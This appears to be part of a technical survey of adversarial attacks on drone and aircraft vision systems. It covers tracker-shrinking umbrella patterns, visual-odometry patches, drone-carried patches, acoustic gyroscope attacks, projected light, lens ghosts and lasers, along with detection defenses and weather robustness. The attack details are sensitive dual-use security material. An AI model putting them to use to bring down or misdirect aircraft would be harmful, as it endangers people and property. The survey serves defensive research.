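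Other research attacks vision models that drones use for tasks besides detecting aircraft. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues propose a patch carried by one drone to mislead the network that steers another. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack on drones that follow a target. Adversarial robustness is also a gap in anti-drone research, where *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection methods, lists it among the topics that current datasets do not cover well.

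A useful first experiment would measure how much an attack delays the first confirmed track, using recorded approaches that begin when the intruder is only a few pixels wide. A closed-loop test of the same attack would then show whether the aircraft still has time to avoid the intruder.

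## Attacks on drone tracking, visual odometry and navigation

Researchers have run closed-loop attack tests on small drones, some with real aircraft in flight. The attacks target the box around a tracked person, the drone's estimate of its own motion, a network that produces steering commands, or the sensor that steadies the camera.

### How apparent size controls distance

A drone in follow mode keeps a fixed distance from a person, usually without measuring that distance. *FlyTrap* describes the common method, in which the user selects a target in one frame. In each later frame, a tracking network finds the region that best matches the target and draws a box around it. The flight software turns the drone to keep the box centered in the frame and flies the drone forward or backward to keep the box the same size.

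As with the width of a runway, an object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels tall. Keeping the box the same size therefore keeps the distance the same, as long as the box covers the same object. If the box shrinks to a region of height $s'$, the drone moves until that region looks as tall as the person did at the starting distance $d_0$:

$$\frac{fs'}{d} = \frac{fs}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = d_0\,\frac{s'}{s}$$

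If the region is half as tall as the person, a drone that started 12 meters away ends up 6 meters away, because the controller is working as designed but using the wrong box.

In the FlyTrap attack, the tracked person opens a patterned umbrella toward the drone to shrink the tracker's bounding box. Earlier attacks mostly made trackers lose the target, which an operator can see and correct by selecting the target again. Under FlyTrap, the tracker still outputs a target with high confidence.

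If the box shrinks only once, the drone stops at a new distance. To keep the drone coming, the box has to cover a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches. The researchers optimized some of their patterns on simulated images from successively shorter distances to get this effect.

*FlyTrap* first reports white-box tests against four tracking networks, from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 meters. A person carried the drone, rather than flying it, toward the umbrella until the box was back to its original size. The two patterns made with the simulated approach brought the drone within 0.5 meters in every run, and the patterns made without it never did. The paper also gives a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within 9 meters, but at least some of the runs started closer than that.

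### Flights with three consumer drones

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, whose software they did not know, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

A net gun can capture a drone from 9 meters, and a known attack on drones' stereo cameras has a range of 6 meters. The researchers counted a distance of 0.5 meters between the drone and the person carrying the umbrella as a crash, because the person can then hit the drone with it.

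Two checks support their explanation. The Mini's remote controller showed the tracking box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, and none of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests. With ten flights, a measured success rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, so the tests do not show that the HoverAir is more vulnerable than the Neo.

The researchers suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini's check on the tracking state. The starting distances may also explain part of the difference, since the lighter drones had only 1.5 meters to cover before a crash.

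*FlyTrap* reports that only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, and it was not one of those that had caused a crash in every white-box run. In digital tests on networks other than the one they were made for, patterns made without the simulated approach scored 13.1% on average, compared with 4.0% for patterns made with it. The patterns that pulled a drone all the way in were therefore more specific to the network they were made for.

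The researchers also tried three defenses that look for inconsistencies. One, PercepGuard, checks whether the box's shape and movement over ten frames fit a pedestrian. Another, VOGUES, compares the box with the output of a separate object detector and a network that estimates body pose. The table shows how often each defense raised an alarm.

| Defense | Person without umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | Original attack | Attack adapted to the defense |
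|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES raised fewer alarms for the adapted attack than for an ordinary umbrella, so its alarm would be weak evidence of an attack. The third defense, VisionGuard, checks for abrupt changes in the drone's motion. In simulation, it missed the attack at every setting, including those at which normal tracking triggered an alarm. All these results assume an attacker who knows the defense, and the researchers did not test the adapted patterns on the commercial drones.

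### How small motion errors become drift

A drone can follow a person knowing only where that person is relative to itself, but to reach a destination it must also know its own position. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* that most small drones rely on GPS alone for this. Where GPS is poor, as it often is between tall buildings, a drone can instead use visual odometry, which estimates how the camera moved between successive frames.

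The drone's position is then the result of a chain of small motions, each with a rotation and a translation:

$$\hat{\delta}_0^{L} = \hat{\delta}_0^{1} \cdot \hat{\delta}_1^{2} \cdots \hat{\delta}_{L-1}^{L}$$

Each estimate builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate, as *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) explains. Rotation errors do the most damage because they turn every later step in the wrong direction. If each step has length $s$ and the network adds the same small heading error $b$ (in radians) every time, the sideways error after $n$ steps is about

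$$e \approx \frac{s\,b\,n^2}{2}$$

At 5 meters per second and 30 frames per second, a drone moves about 17 centimeters between frames. A heading bias of 0.05 degrees per frame puts its estimated position 5.3 meters to one side after 270 frames, or nine seconds of flight. Random heading errors of the same size, with an independent sign in each frame, would typically shift it by about 0.4 meters.

### Patches against visual odometry

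*Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022) describes a white-box attack on TartanVO, a learned odometry network. The attack optimizes each patch over whole flight paths to maximize the distance between the drone's estimated and true positions.

Most of the work took place in a simulated city. The patch was a 30-meter square, like a billboard on a building. The drone started about 50 meters away, where the patch filled about 22% of the picture on average. It flew 100 paths, each about 10 meters long, from ten starting positions. Random patterns had little effect on the network, but optimized patches substantially increased its error, even on paths from starting positions left out of the optimization.

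They then tested the patches in a closed loop, with navigation software steering toward a target using TartanVO's position estimates. In ten simulated flights of 45 meters, the patches again caused deviations. As in the taxiing example in the first section, the aircraft moves off course while its estimated track looks normal.

The researchers gave TartanVO the true length of each step, reasoning that a drone can estimate it from its speed. The patch could therefore change the direction of the estimated path but not its length. An attacker could also exploit errors in length if the system had to estimate it from the images.

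The test with real images was more limited. Nemcovsky and colleagues recorded 48 flights of a DJI Tello, a small consumer drone, in an indoor arena where a motion-capture system measured its true path. They then used software to replace a screen at the edge of the arena with the patch in the recorded frames, matching the perspective and brightness. They found a weakness comparable to the one in simulation. But because the patch was added after the flights, it could not steer the drone. The flights were also only about 1.6 meters and 45 frames long, so a steady bias had little time to build up.

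Later studies extended the attack to related methods. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues attack visual SLAM, which combines odometry with a map that the vehicle builds as it moves. SLAM can normally correct its drift when it recognizes a place it has passed before. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori use a patch with moving content to attack odometry that tracks distinctive points in the image, and they report serious errors in simulation. This kind of odometry assumes a still scene, so it can mistake movement on a display for movement of the camera. Replacing the neural network with conventional geometry would therefore not remove the problem.

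### Networks that steer the drone

Some drones use a network whose output goes almost directly to the controls. DroNet, a small, publicly available network for flying through city streets, takes one image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. Its developers trained it on images from cars and bicycles, because collecting such data with a drone would have endangered people on the street.

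In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2022), Tian and colleagues attack DroNet with two white-box methods that alter single images. Hanfeld and colleagues point out that both methods are untargeted, so an attack might accidentally improve the flight. DroNet's steering and collision outputs also carry different risks. A collision probability that is too high may make the drone brake unnecessarily, while one that is too low leaves an obstacle undetected. The taxiing studies also showed that an error on a single image has little effect unless more errors follow.

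### Patches carried by another drone

The flying patches mentioned in the previous section are a targeted attack on a Crazyflie, a drone about the size of a hand. The drone uses a network called PULP-Frontnet to estimate where a person is relative to it, and its controller steers to keep that person in the center of the view. A second drone carries a printed patch into the camera's view to make the network output a false position, which the first drone follows.

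A patch on a wall stays where it is, but a flying attacker can choose where the patch appears. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore optimized the patch $P$ and its position and size in the image, $T$, together. For a single false position $\bar{p}$, the problem is

$$\min_{P,\,T} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{S}} \left\| \bar{p} - f(\text{place}(C, P, T)) \right\|$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of camera images $C$ and $f$ is the network. With several false positions, each one gets its own $T$, and the attacker moves from one to another to steer the victim.

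The first paper tested the idea only on stored images. The second, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), also tested the network with the rounded weights it uses on the drone. When the researchers optimized the patch but placed it at random, the network's output was on average 0.16 meters from the false position. Optimizing the patch and its placement together reduced that distance to 0.05 meters.

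In real flights, they tried to make the victim follow a smooth curve that reached half a meter to each side. They measured its average distance from that curve in three situations:

- With only a person in view, it was 0.57 meters.
- With only the attacking drone, it was 0.47 meters.
- With both, it was 0.34 meters.

The victim did follow the attacker, but these numbers are weak evidence of precise control. If the curve was roughly a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have been about 0.32 meters away on average. The researchers also say that in the second half of the last test, the person distracted the victim and happened to walk in a way that brought the drone closer to the intended curve. Drag on the patch slowed the attacking drone, which increased the error in the two tests that used it.

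### Detecting an attack from the network's reasons

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect attacks on a guidance network by monitoring which inputs drive its decisions. They trained the network by trial and error to fly a simulated drone past obstacles to a goal about 20 meters away. The network's inputs were the distance and bearing to the goal and a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance.

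A white-box digital attack on the depth image, applied for five consecutive steps starting at a random moment, cut the share of completed flights from 97% to 35%. The attack could not change the distance and bearing to the goal, which limited its effect. For example, when the goal was far to one side, the bearing could outweigh the altered image.

The detectors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among several players. Here the players are the network's inputs. The value for input $i$ is the average change in the output when that input joins a group $S$ of the others:

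$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!} \left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs. Calculating this exactly for every pixel would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation called SHAP. In normal flight, the edges of obstacles tend to have high values. An attack can leave the depth image looking almost unchanged while shifting the high values to pixels that should not matter.

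The first detector examined these values as an image. It needed more than 300,000 of them at every step and classified 80% of its test cases correctly. The second tracked only 48 values from inside the network over ten steps. It classified 91% correctly and was fast enough to run in flight.

An accuracy of 91% is low for a monitor that runs continuously. If the detector was equally good at recognizing attacked and normal inputs, about 9% of checks in normal flight would raise a false alarm. The design stops the drone at each alarm, so a drone that checked once a second would stop about every 11 seconds. The attack was also not designed to avoid detection. Adapting an attack to do so can greatly weaken a defense, as when PercepGuard fell from 60.7% to 2.8%.

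### Sound against the camera's stabilizer

An attacker can also mislead a tracker without adding anything unusual to the scene. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorized mount that senses rotation with a gyroscope and turns the camera the other way to keep the picture steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the gyroscope with sound.

A gyroscope on a chip contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound near its natural frequency can shake it as a real rotation would. The electronics sample this vibration much more slowly than it oscillates, so it can look like a slow turn, just as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. The gimbal swings the camera to correct for this false rotation, and the target jumps to a different part of the image. Trackers are designed for objects that move smoothly from frame to frame, so the tracker may switch to another person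 nearby.

In simulations with five trackers and two commercial gimbals, the attack made the tracker switch to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials, and either switch or lose the target in 93.6%. Better trackers were no more resistant, and those that compared the targets' appearance often switched more readily, because they found a plausible match in the second person where a simpler tracker might have lost both people. The attack was less effective when the camera ran at 60 frames per second instead of 30, since the image moves less between frames.

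Li and colleagues report a 95.5% disruption rate in physical tests, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on a bench. In the ten flight trials, the drone's own tracker switched targets six times and lost the target twice. The researchers used a commercial drone, which they did not name at the manufacturer's request.

The flight trials also required attaching a sound-producing device and a motion sensor to the hovering drone. The contactless version worked only on the bench, with a loudspeaker about 10 centimeters from the gimbal. The researchers cite other work suggesting that sound or lasers could reach much farther, but they did not test this on a flying drone. For now, Banshee is better evidence that someone with access to a drone could attack it than that someone could do so from the ground.

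Shielding the gyroscope from sound would address the cause but require redesigning the gimbal. Software could instead compare the gyroscope's readings with the motion visible in the images, although an attacker might be able to defeat that check too.

### From drones to airliners

The strongest evidence for physical attacks in aviation comes from small drones, mainly because they are easy to test. They fly within a few meters of their target, so the camera can pick up detail in a pattern small enough for a person to carry. They also fly slowly, which keeps the pattern in view for many frames. A crash costs perhaps a few hundred dollars and, with basic precautions, hurts nobody. Researchers can therefore repeat an attack on a commercial drone in flight ten times and count how often it works, which no one could do with an airliner.

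The same conditions limit what the tests show about larger aircraft. A pattern would have to be 250 meters across to look as big from 3,000 meters as a one-meter umbrella does from 12. The odometry patch, already the size of a building, would have to be 1.8 kilometers wide. Viewing conditions also change faster for an airliner, which covers 12 meters in a sixth of a second on approach at 140 knots.

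A follow-mode drone directly controls its distance to the target, so a bounding box half as tall makes it halve that distance. A landing aircraft that follows angles to the runway would barely react to a wrong distance estimate. A landing system can also store the runway's real dimensions and location, while a follow-mode drone gets its target from a single frame that the user selected.

Even among drones, the results depend on the task. FlyTrap works only on a drone that follows a person, so it would not affect a delivery drone on a GPS route. For an airliner, taxiing is most like the drone tests, because the camera is within meters of the pavement and the aircraft may move at only 5 meters per second, as the simulated drone did in the odometry study. But a taxiing system follows fixed markings on a mapped surface, and an attacker cannot keep turning those markings toward the camera as a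 person can with an umbrella.

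## Projected light, lasers and glare

The umbrellas and billboards in the drone tests had to be in front of the camera. An attacker can also alter an image with light, which leaves nothing behind and can be switched off at any moment. The attacker can project light onto a surface, such as a sign or the pavement, which changes how it looks to every camera that sees it, or shine light into a lens, which changes that camera's image but not the scene.

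### Why daylight defeats a projector

A projector can only add light. It cannot turn a white marking black, and the dark parts of a projected picture are just places where it adds almost nothing. Let $A$ be the ambient illuminance, meaning the light that reaches each square meter of the surface, measured in lux. If the projector adds $P$, the lit part of the surface is brighter than the unlit part by a factor of

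$$C = \frac{A+P}{A} = 1 + \frac{P}{A}$$

The color of the surface cancels out, because both parts reflect the same share of the light.

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, projected about 800 lux onto a stop sign. For the ambient level, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, measured 30 lux on a road at night, with a car's headlights on, and 40,000 lux at noon. The same projector would then give

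$$C_{\text{night}} = 1 + \frac{800}{30} \approx 28, \qquad C_{\text{noon}} = 1 + \frac{800}{40{,}000} = 1.02$$

The projected pattern is 28 times as bright as its surroundings at night but only 2% brighter at noon, a difference of about one brightness level in the middle of an 8-bit scale. The linear example in the first section shows that a perturbation this small can matter, but only if the attacker controls every pixel exactly, which a projector shining on rough pavement cannot do.

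Imitating paint takes even more light. If white paint reflects five times as much light as the asphalt around it, a projector has to add four times the ambient level to make the asphalt look like paint. At noon that would be 160,000 lux, which is more than direct sunlight provides. The shadow attack on lane keeping avoided this problem because it blocked sunlight instead of adding light.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured how quickly the effect fades. They used a white-box attack to make two object detectors miss the sign and optimized a new pattern for each light level. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign at distances of 1 to 12 meters.

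| Ambient light | Projected light relative to ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 times | 100% | 97.1% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% |

Offices are typically lit to about 500 lux, so ordinary indoor lighting was nearly enough to stop the attack on these two detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognized the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which light projected onto the sign's face does not change. A runway detector that relied on the pavement's outline might be harder to mislead for the same reason, though no one appears to have tested this.

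### From one viewpoint to many

Early projector attacks worked from a single camera position. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) tested an attack in an office with a web camera and a classifier for tiny images. They projected a small colored square and used a search program to adjust its position and color. The classifier's confidence in the correct label fell from 98% to 22% for a printed picture of a horse and from 89% to 43% for a toy car, which it labeled "truck" instead.

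The second round of tests makes these results less impressive. Light disrupted the classification of toys from six of the ten classes tested. Horses and cars were among the four unaffected classes, although the toys and the lighting had changed since the first round. Plain white light was often as disruptive as an optimized pattern. It cut the average confidence in a toy airplane from 100% to 15%, compared with 13% for the optimized light and 11% for a randomly placed square. For that toy, the experiment mostly showed that the classifier was sensitive to lighting.

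Later researchers tried to make the patterns hard to see. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, point out that a projector cannot reproduce every digital perturbation, because it cannot reach areas in shadow or exceed its maximum brightness. They optimized the pattern through a network they had trained to predict what the camera would record for any projected image, but its predictions held for only one camera position.

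Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, removed this restriction. They photographed each scene from 18 positions under different projections and built a 3D model that predicts how any pattern will look from any position. They then searched for a single pattern $x$ that lowers the average score of the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_k w_k \, z_k(\hat{I}_{x,v})$$

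Here $V$ is the set of positions, $\hat{I}_{x,v}$ is the predicted image from position $v$, $z_k$ is the score that classifier $k$ gives the correct label, and $w_k$ is that classifier's weight. Whenever the attack worked well enough in the model, the program switched to making the pattern less visible. The method is expectation over transformation with a detailed model of one real scene in place of random backgrounds.

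They tested the projections on five real scenes, from 20 new camera positions each, against three classifiers that they had also used in the optimization. The pattern caused a wrong label in 74.9% of trials, compared with 58.3% for SPAA. Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder, with success rates of 32.0% and 7.2%. In a separate test on three other scenes, the number of positions used in the optimization made a large difference:

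| Positions used | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The attack therefore works when the camera moves, but the scene must stay fixed. Even a slight movement of the object can misalign the projection, and preparing one scene took 45 minutes to an hour of computing. In the scene for which Han and colleagues list distances, the camera was 63 to 75 centimeters from the object. They also had trouble with dark surfaces, which absorb much of the projected light, and asphalt is dark. The classifiers only had to name an object, so the experiment did not test whether projected light can shift where a network locates the corners of an object it still recognizes.

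### Light sent into the lens

In GhostImage, the light goes straight into the camera. Most of it passes through the lens, but a little first bounces between the glass surfaces and forms faint shapes called ghosts elsewhere in the image, as sunlight often does in ordinary photographs. Man and colleagues found that a ghost formed by projector light can contain a coarse picture. They used this to make false traffic signs appear in the image and to change how a classifier labeled real ones.

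The ghost gets coarser with distance because the projected image spreads out and less of it enters the lens. In tests, the ghost contained 32 by 32 blocks at one meter and only 2 by 2 at five meters. Shrunken pictures of real signs planted a false sign in 41% of trials at one meter and 10% at five, and changed a real sign in 33% at one meter and 0% at five. Patterns optimized against the known classifier did much better, succeeding in up to 100% of laboratory trials.

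Automatic exposure can help the attacker. When bright light enters the lens, the camera reduces its exposure, and the real scene gets darker. If the attacker's light adds an illuminance $I$ at the camera and the surroundings provide $I_{\text{env}}$, the scene's brightness changes by a factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{\text{env}}}{I + I_{\text{env}}}$$

An extra 30 lux at the lens halves the brightness of the scene at night, when the surroundings are at 30 lux, but changes it by less than 0.1% at noon.

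Outdoor tests from about four meters away fit this pattern. With the camera on the hood of a car facing a stop sign, the attack never worked at noon. It succeeded in 51% of trials at dusk, when ambient light was 4,000 lux, and in 43% at night. At only 600 lux, the projector in SLAP failed in most frames against three of the four networks tested, though it misled one sign classifier in more than half. The two experiments used different equipment and mostly different networks, but a direct beam has an advantage because it does not lose most of its light to a surface that scatters it in every direction.

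### What happens when the camera moves

A pattern projected onto flat pavement grows and changes shape with the surface as the camera approaches, just as paint would. An attacker can therefore account for the camera's movement as with a printed patch. Lovisotto and colleagues tested a pattern projected onto a sign shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, filming it from a car that approached at 10 to 15 kilometers per hour. Between 18 and 7 meters from the sign, the attack succeeded in every frame against two sign classifiers and in over 77% of frames against two detectors. The networks analyzed the video but did not control the car, so this was not a closed-loop test.

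A lens ghost does not stay attached to anything in the scene. Man and colleagues found that a ghost lies on the line through the light source and the center of the image, at

$$G = O - \frac{A_s - O}{r}$$

where $A_s$ is the position of the light source in the image, $O$ is the center, and $r$ is a constant for each ghost. If $r = 1$, the ghost is directly opposite the light.

If an attacker has placed such a ghost over a runway and the aircraft turns slightly, so that the scene and the light source shift 10 pixels to the right, the ghost moves 10 pixels to the left and ends up 20 pixels from its target. For the camera with a 3,000-pixel focal length in the landing examples, a turn of only 0.2 degrees causes this shift. The runway is 45 pixels wide at 3,000 meters, so the ghost is off target by almost half the runway's width. To keep the ghost in place, the attacker would have to measure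 and correct for every small turn of the aircraft.

### A test on a flying drone

No one appears to have published a test of projected light or lens ghosts against a network that detects runways or other aircraft, or guides an aircraft along a taxiway. The closest experiment targeted a small drone's obstacle-avoidance cameras.

Many drones measure distance with a pair of cameras. Software finds the same object in both images and calculates its distance as

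$$z = \frac{fb}{p_l - p_r}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, $b$ is the distance between the cameras, and $p_l$ and $p_r$ are the object's horizontal positions in the left and right images. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, aimed two lights at the cameras so that the software mistook them, or their ghosts, for a single object. If the wrong match makes the difference $p_l - p_r$ three times too large, the object seems to be at a third of its real distance.

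The researchers tested a DJI Phantom 4 Pro without knowing how its software worked. The drone registered false obstacles from up to 15 meters away at night and 8 meters in daylight. It reacts only to obstacles that seem closer than 6 meters, and at night the lights could cause such a reading from up to 13 meters away. In a flight test, the drone stopped in the air and did not move forward when the pilot pushed the throttle. When set to steer around obstacles, it drifted off course.

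This experiment shows that light alone can change the path of a real aircraft. The attack did not need an accurate false picture, because the drone reacted to any obstacle that seemed close enough. Zhou and colleagues also fed images from the attack to three learned distance estimators. False matches from lights misled all three, and those from ghosts misled two.

However, the test conditions favored the attack. The drone flew at 1 meter per second, 2 to 3 meters above the ground, and the daytime tests took place at 4,000 lux, the level that Man and colleagues measured at dusk. Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger daylight, faster flight or greater height could make the attack fail.

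### From a drone to an aircraft on approach

An airliner on approach would cross a 15-meter range almost instantly, so an attacker would need a much longer one. Light from a spreading beam weakens with the square of the distance, so a projector that works at 13 meters would deliver about 530 times less light at 300 meters. A narrower beam would lose less light but would be harder to keep on the lens, because a lens 5 millimeters across spans a thousandth of a degree from 300 meters away. At that distance, a setup like the one in GhostImage could not put even two blocks of a pattern into the lens, so the ghost would be a patch of a single color.

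Projecting light onto the runway avoids the aiming problem, but the light has to cover a large area. A 2,000-lumen office projector can light one square meter at 2,000 lux. Spread over a 30-meter stretch of a 45-meter-wide runway, the same light provides 1.5 lux.

Runway lights are another obstacle at night, when projection works best. A high-intensity runway edge light has an intensity of about 10,000 candela toward arriving aircraft. If asphalt reflects a tenth of the light evenly in all directions, a square meter lit by the projector at 800 lux sends about 1.3 candela toward an aircraft on a 3-degree path. The projector cannot dim the real lights, and if they make the camera shorten its exposure, the projected pattern appears darker in the image.

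Taxiing at night is a more plausible setting. The camera is close to the pavement, the aircraft moves slowly, and taxiway lights are much dimmer. In their taxiing study, Chakraborty and Bansal brightened a painted strip in a night image, and the position error grew as the strip got brighter. They edited the image digitally, but a projector also works by brightening a surface. An attacker would still need a clear view of the pavement from close by, and the aircraft's own lights would weaken the pattern.

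### Laser strikes

People already aim lasers at aircraft often. Pilots in the United States reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, about 30 a day, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). That was 14% fewer than in 2024. The FAA's yearly figures rose from 7,398 in 2016 to a record 13,304 in 2023. These totals also depend on how often pilots report the strikes.

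Lasers pointed at aircraft today are a danger to the crew. The FAA warns that a laser can light up the entire flight deck of an arriving or departing aircraft and cause flash blindness, and it has recorded 328 eye injuries since 2010. These figures show that people can hit an aircraft with a beam and that many are willing to try, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried to mislead a camera.

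To dazzle a camera, an attacker only has to saturate enough of the sensor to hide the runway. Steering the aircraft by misleading its vision network takes much more skill, because the light has to leave a believable runway in the image and move its corners in a chosen direction, frame after frame. A distant laser floods the lens with one color and gives the attacker little control over the details.

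A dazzled network can still produce a wrong answer by accident. Valentin and colleagues' corner-finding network always returned four corners, so glare over part of the runway could produce a false position instead of none. The error would probably change abruptly as the glare moved, which would make it easier to notice than a steady bias. In detect and avoid, glare could hide an intruder without warning unless the system reported that its camera was blinded.

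## Weather, lighting and camera faults

Fog, rain, glare, blur and sensor noise that no attacker has designed are called common corruptions. The sun, for example, can dazzle a camera as a laser can. Aircraft encounter these conditions regularly, and an attacker can wait for them to occur.

### Average and worst-case performance

Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a disturbance, such as the density of the fog and the angle of the sun, and let $e(\theta)$ be the system's error at those settings. Most benchmarks report the average error over a list of settings, while a worst-case test reports the largest error:

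$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(\theta_i) \;\le\; \max_i \, e(\theta_i)$$

A landing system's average success rate can be much higher than its success rate in the worst conditions. Suppose a system works at 97 of 100 sun angles and fails at the other three. Its average success rate across those angles is 97%, but it fails on every evening approach to an airport where the evening sun sits at one of the three bad angles.

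In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated landing system that used keypoints and PnP from 2,300 meters out. They varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 was normal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway. To pass, the aircraft had to stay inside a series of boxes that shrank toward the touchdown point. They found a cluster of light and sun-angle settings in which the aircraft failed.

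The software sampled about 40,000 images to estimate how large the pose errors could be, then computed the paths that such errors could produce. If a path left the boxes, the software discarded the light settings with large errors and repeated the check. After 12 rounds, no path left the boxes under the remaining settings.

The network failed in most settings with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also failed in a small range of settings close to normal light, with the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for it to find the keypoints. In dim light, the same sun angles helped because the sun made up for the missing ambient light. A developer who tested light level and sun angle separately could draw the wrong conclusion about both.

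All 30 simulated landings within the accepted settings passed, and eight of the ten outside them failed. With only 30 trials, the true failure rate within the accepted settings could still be almost 10%. The learned error bounds covered only about 92% of the sampled estimates. The simulated aircraft also flew at 10 meters per second, a seventh of an airliner's approach speed.

### How fog hides a runway

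A standard fog model has two parts: light from the scene fades with distance, and the fog scatters daylight (called airlight) into the camera. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, write it as

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a surface in clear air, $I$ is its brightness in the image, $A$ is the airlight, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. If visibility $V$ means the distance at which 5% of the light is left, then $\beta \approx 3/V$.

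For two surfaces side by side, such as a runway and the grass next to it, the airlight is the same and cancels out. The difference between them shrinks to

$$\Delta I = t\,\Delta J$$

The table assumes that the grass is 40 brightness levels lighter than the runway in clear air, in an 8-bit image.

| Distance to runway | Difference left, 5 km visibility | Difference left, 1 km visibility |
|---|---|---|
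| 280 m | 34 levels | 17 levels |
| 1,000 m | 22 levels | 2 levels |
| 3,000 m | 7 levels | none |
| 6,000 m | 1 level | none |

Even haze or mist with 5 kilometers of visibility changes the pixels a great deal. If the runway has a brightness of 90 and the airlight (light scattered by the haze) has a brightness of 200, the runway appears at 182 from 3,000 meters away. That change of 92 levels is 13 times the change that drove the simulated aircraft off the taxiway in the TaxiNet stress test. A limit on pixel changes loose enough to allow ordinary haze would also let an attacker erase the runway markings. Researchers therefore usually describe weather with a few physical settings and search over those, as Theau and Ducoffe did with roll and contrast.

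Fog also obscures the far end of a runway more than the near end. When a camera is 1,000 meters short of a 3,000-meter runway in 5-kilometer visibility, 55% of the light from the near threshold reaches it, but only 9% of the light from the far end does. A network might therefore locate the near corners accurately but the far ones poorly.

In this model, fog would also help digital attacks but not patterns on the ground, which fade along with the runway. A digital perturbation is added after the light has passed through the fog, so it keeps its full strength while the runway fades. At 3,000 meters in this haze, it is six times as strong relative to the runway as in clear air, and so is sensor noise.

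Pouladi and colleagues used the model to add five densities of fog to images of small drones. At the highest density, 2.7% of the light from the most distant points got through, about the same as for the runway at 6,000 meters in the haze described above. The detectors mostly failed by missing drones, with few extra false alarms. A tracker cannot follow a drone that the detector misses.

The tracking score for one video was 1 minus the total number of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups per true object. With a small detector trained only on clear images, the score fell from 1.00 in clear air to 0.27 at the middle fog density and zero at the highest. With a copy trained on a set of images that was half foggy, the score was still 0.57 at the highest density. Using a second network to remove the fog before detection was less reliable than training on foggy images. It raised the score from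 zero to 0.28 with the detector trained only on clear images, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.11 with a larger detector whose training included foggy images.

The same formula produced the fog for training and for testing, so these gains may be smaller in real fog.

### Seven corruptions in air-to-air images

The main benchmark for detect and avoid is AOT-C. Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024), in *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, made it by applying seven corruptions, each at four severities, to test images from the Airborne Object Tracking dataset. They then tested eight detectors trained on the unaltered images. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 58.5 on clear images to 35.7 on corrupted ones.

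The losses differ greatly between corruptions. These are averages over the eight detectors, calculated from the published scores:

| Corruption | Average precision | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 54.8 | 3.7 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| Blur (far focus) | 44.4 | 14.1 |
| Fewer color levels | 34.2 | 24.3 |
| Blur (near focus) | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| Low light | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Sensor noise | 13.8 | 44.6 |

Arsenos and colleagues' conclusion that adverse weather does not significantly affect accuracy holds for the fog and rain they tested, but not for low light, which they also count as weather. Low light halved the average score. YOLOv5 scored slightly higher in fog than in clear air (66.0 against 64.6), but the tests excluded fog dense enough to hide the aircraft, because the researchers designed the corruptions to keep it visible at every severity.

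The published scores are also averages over the four severities, with no separate score for each, so a detector that degrades steadily could get the same result as one that collapses at the highest severity.

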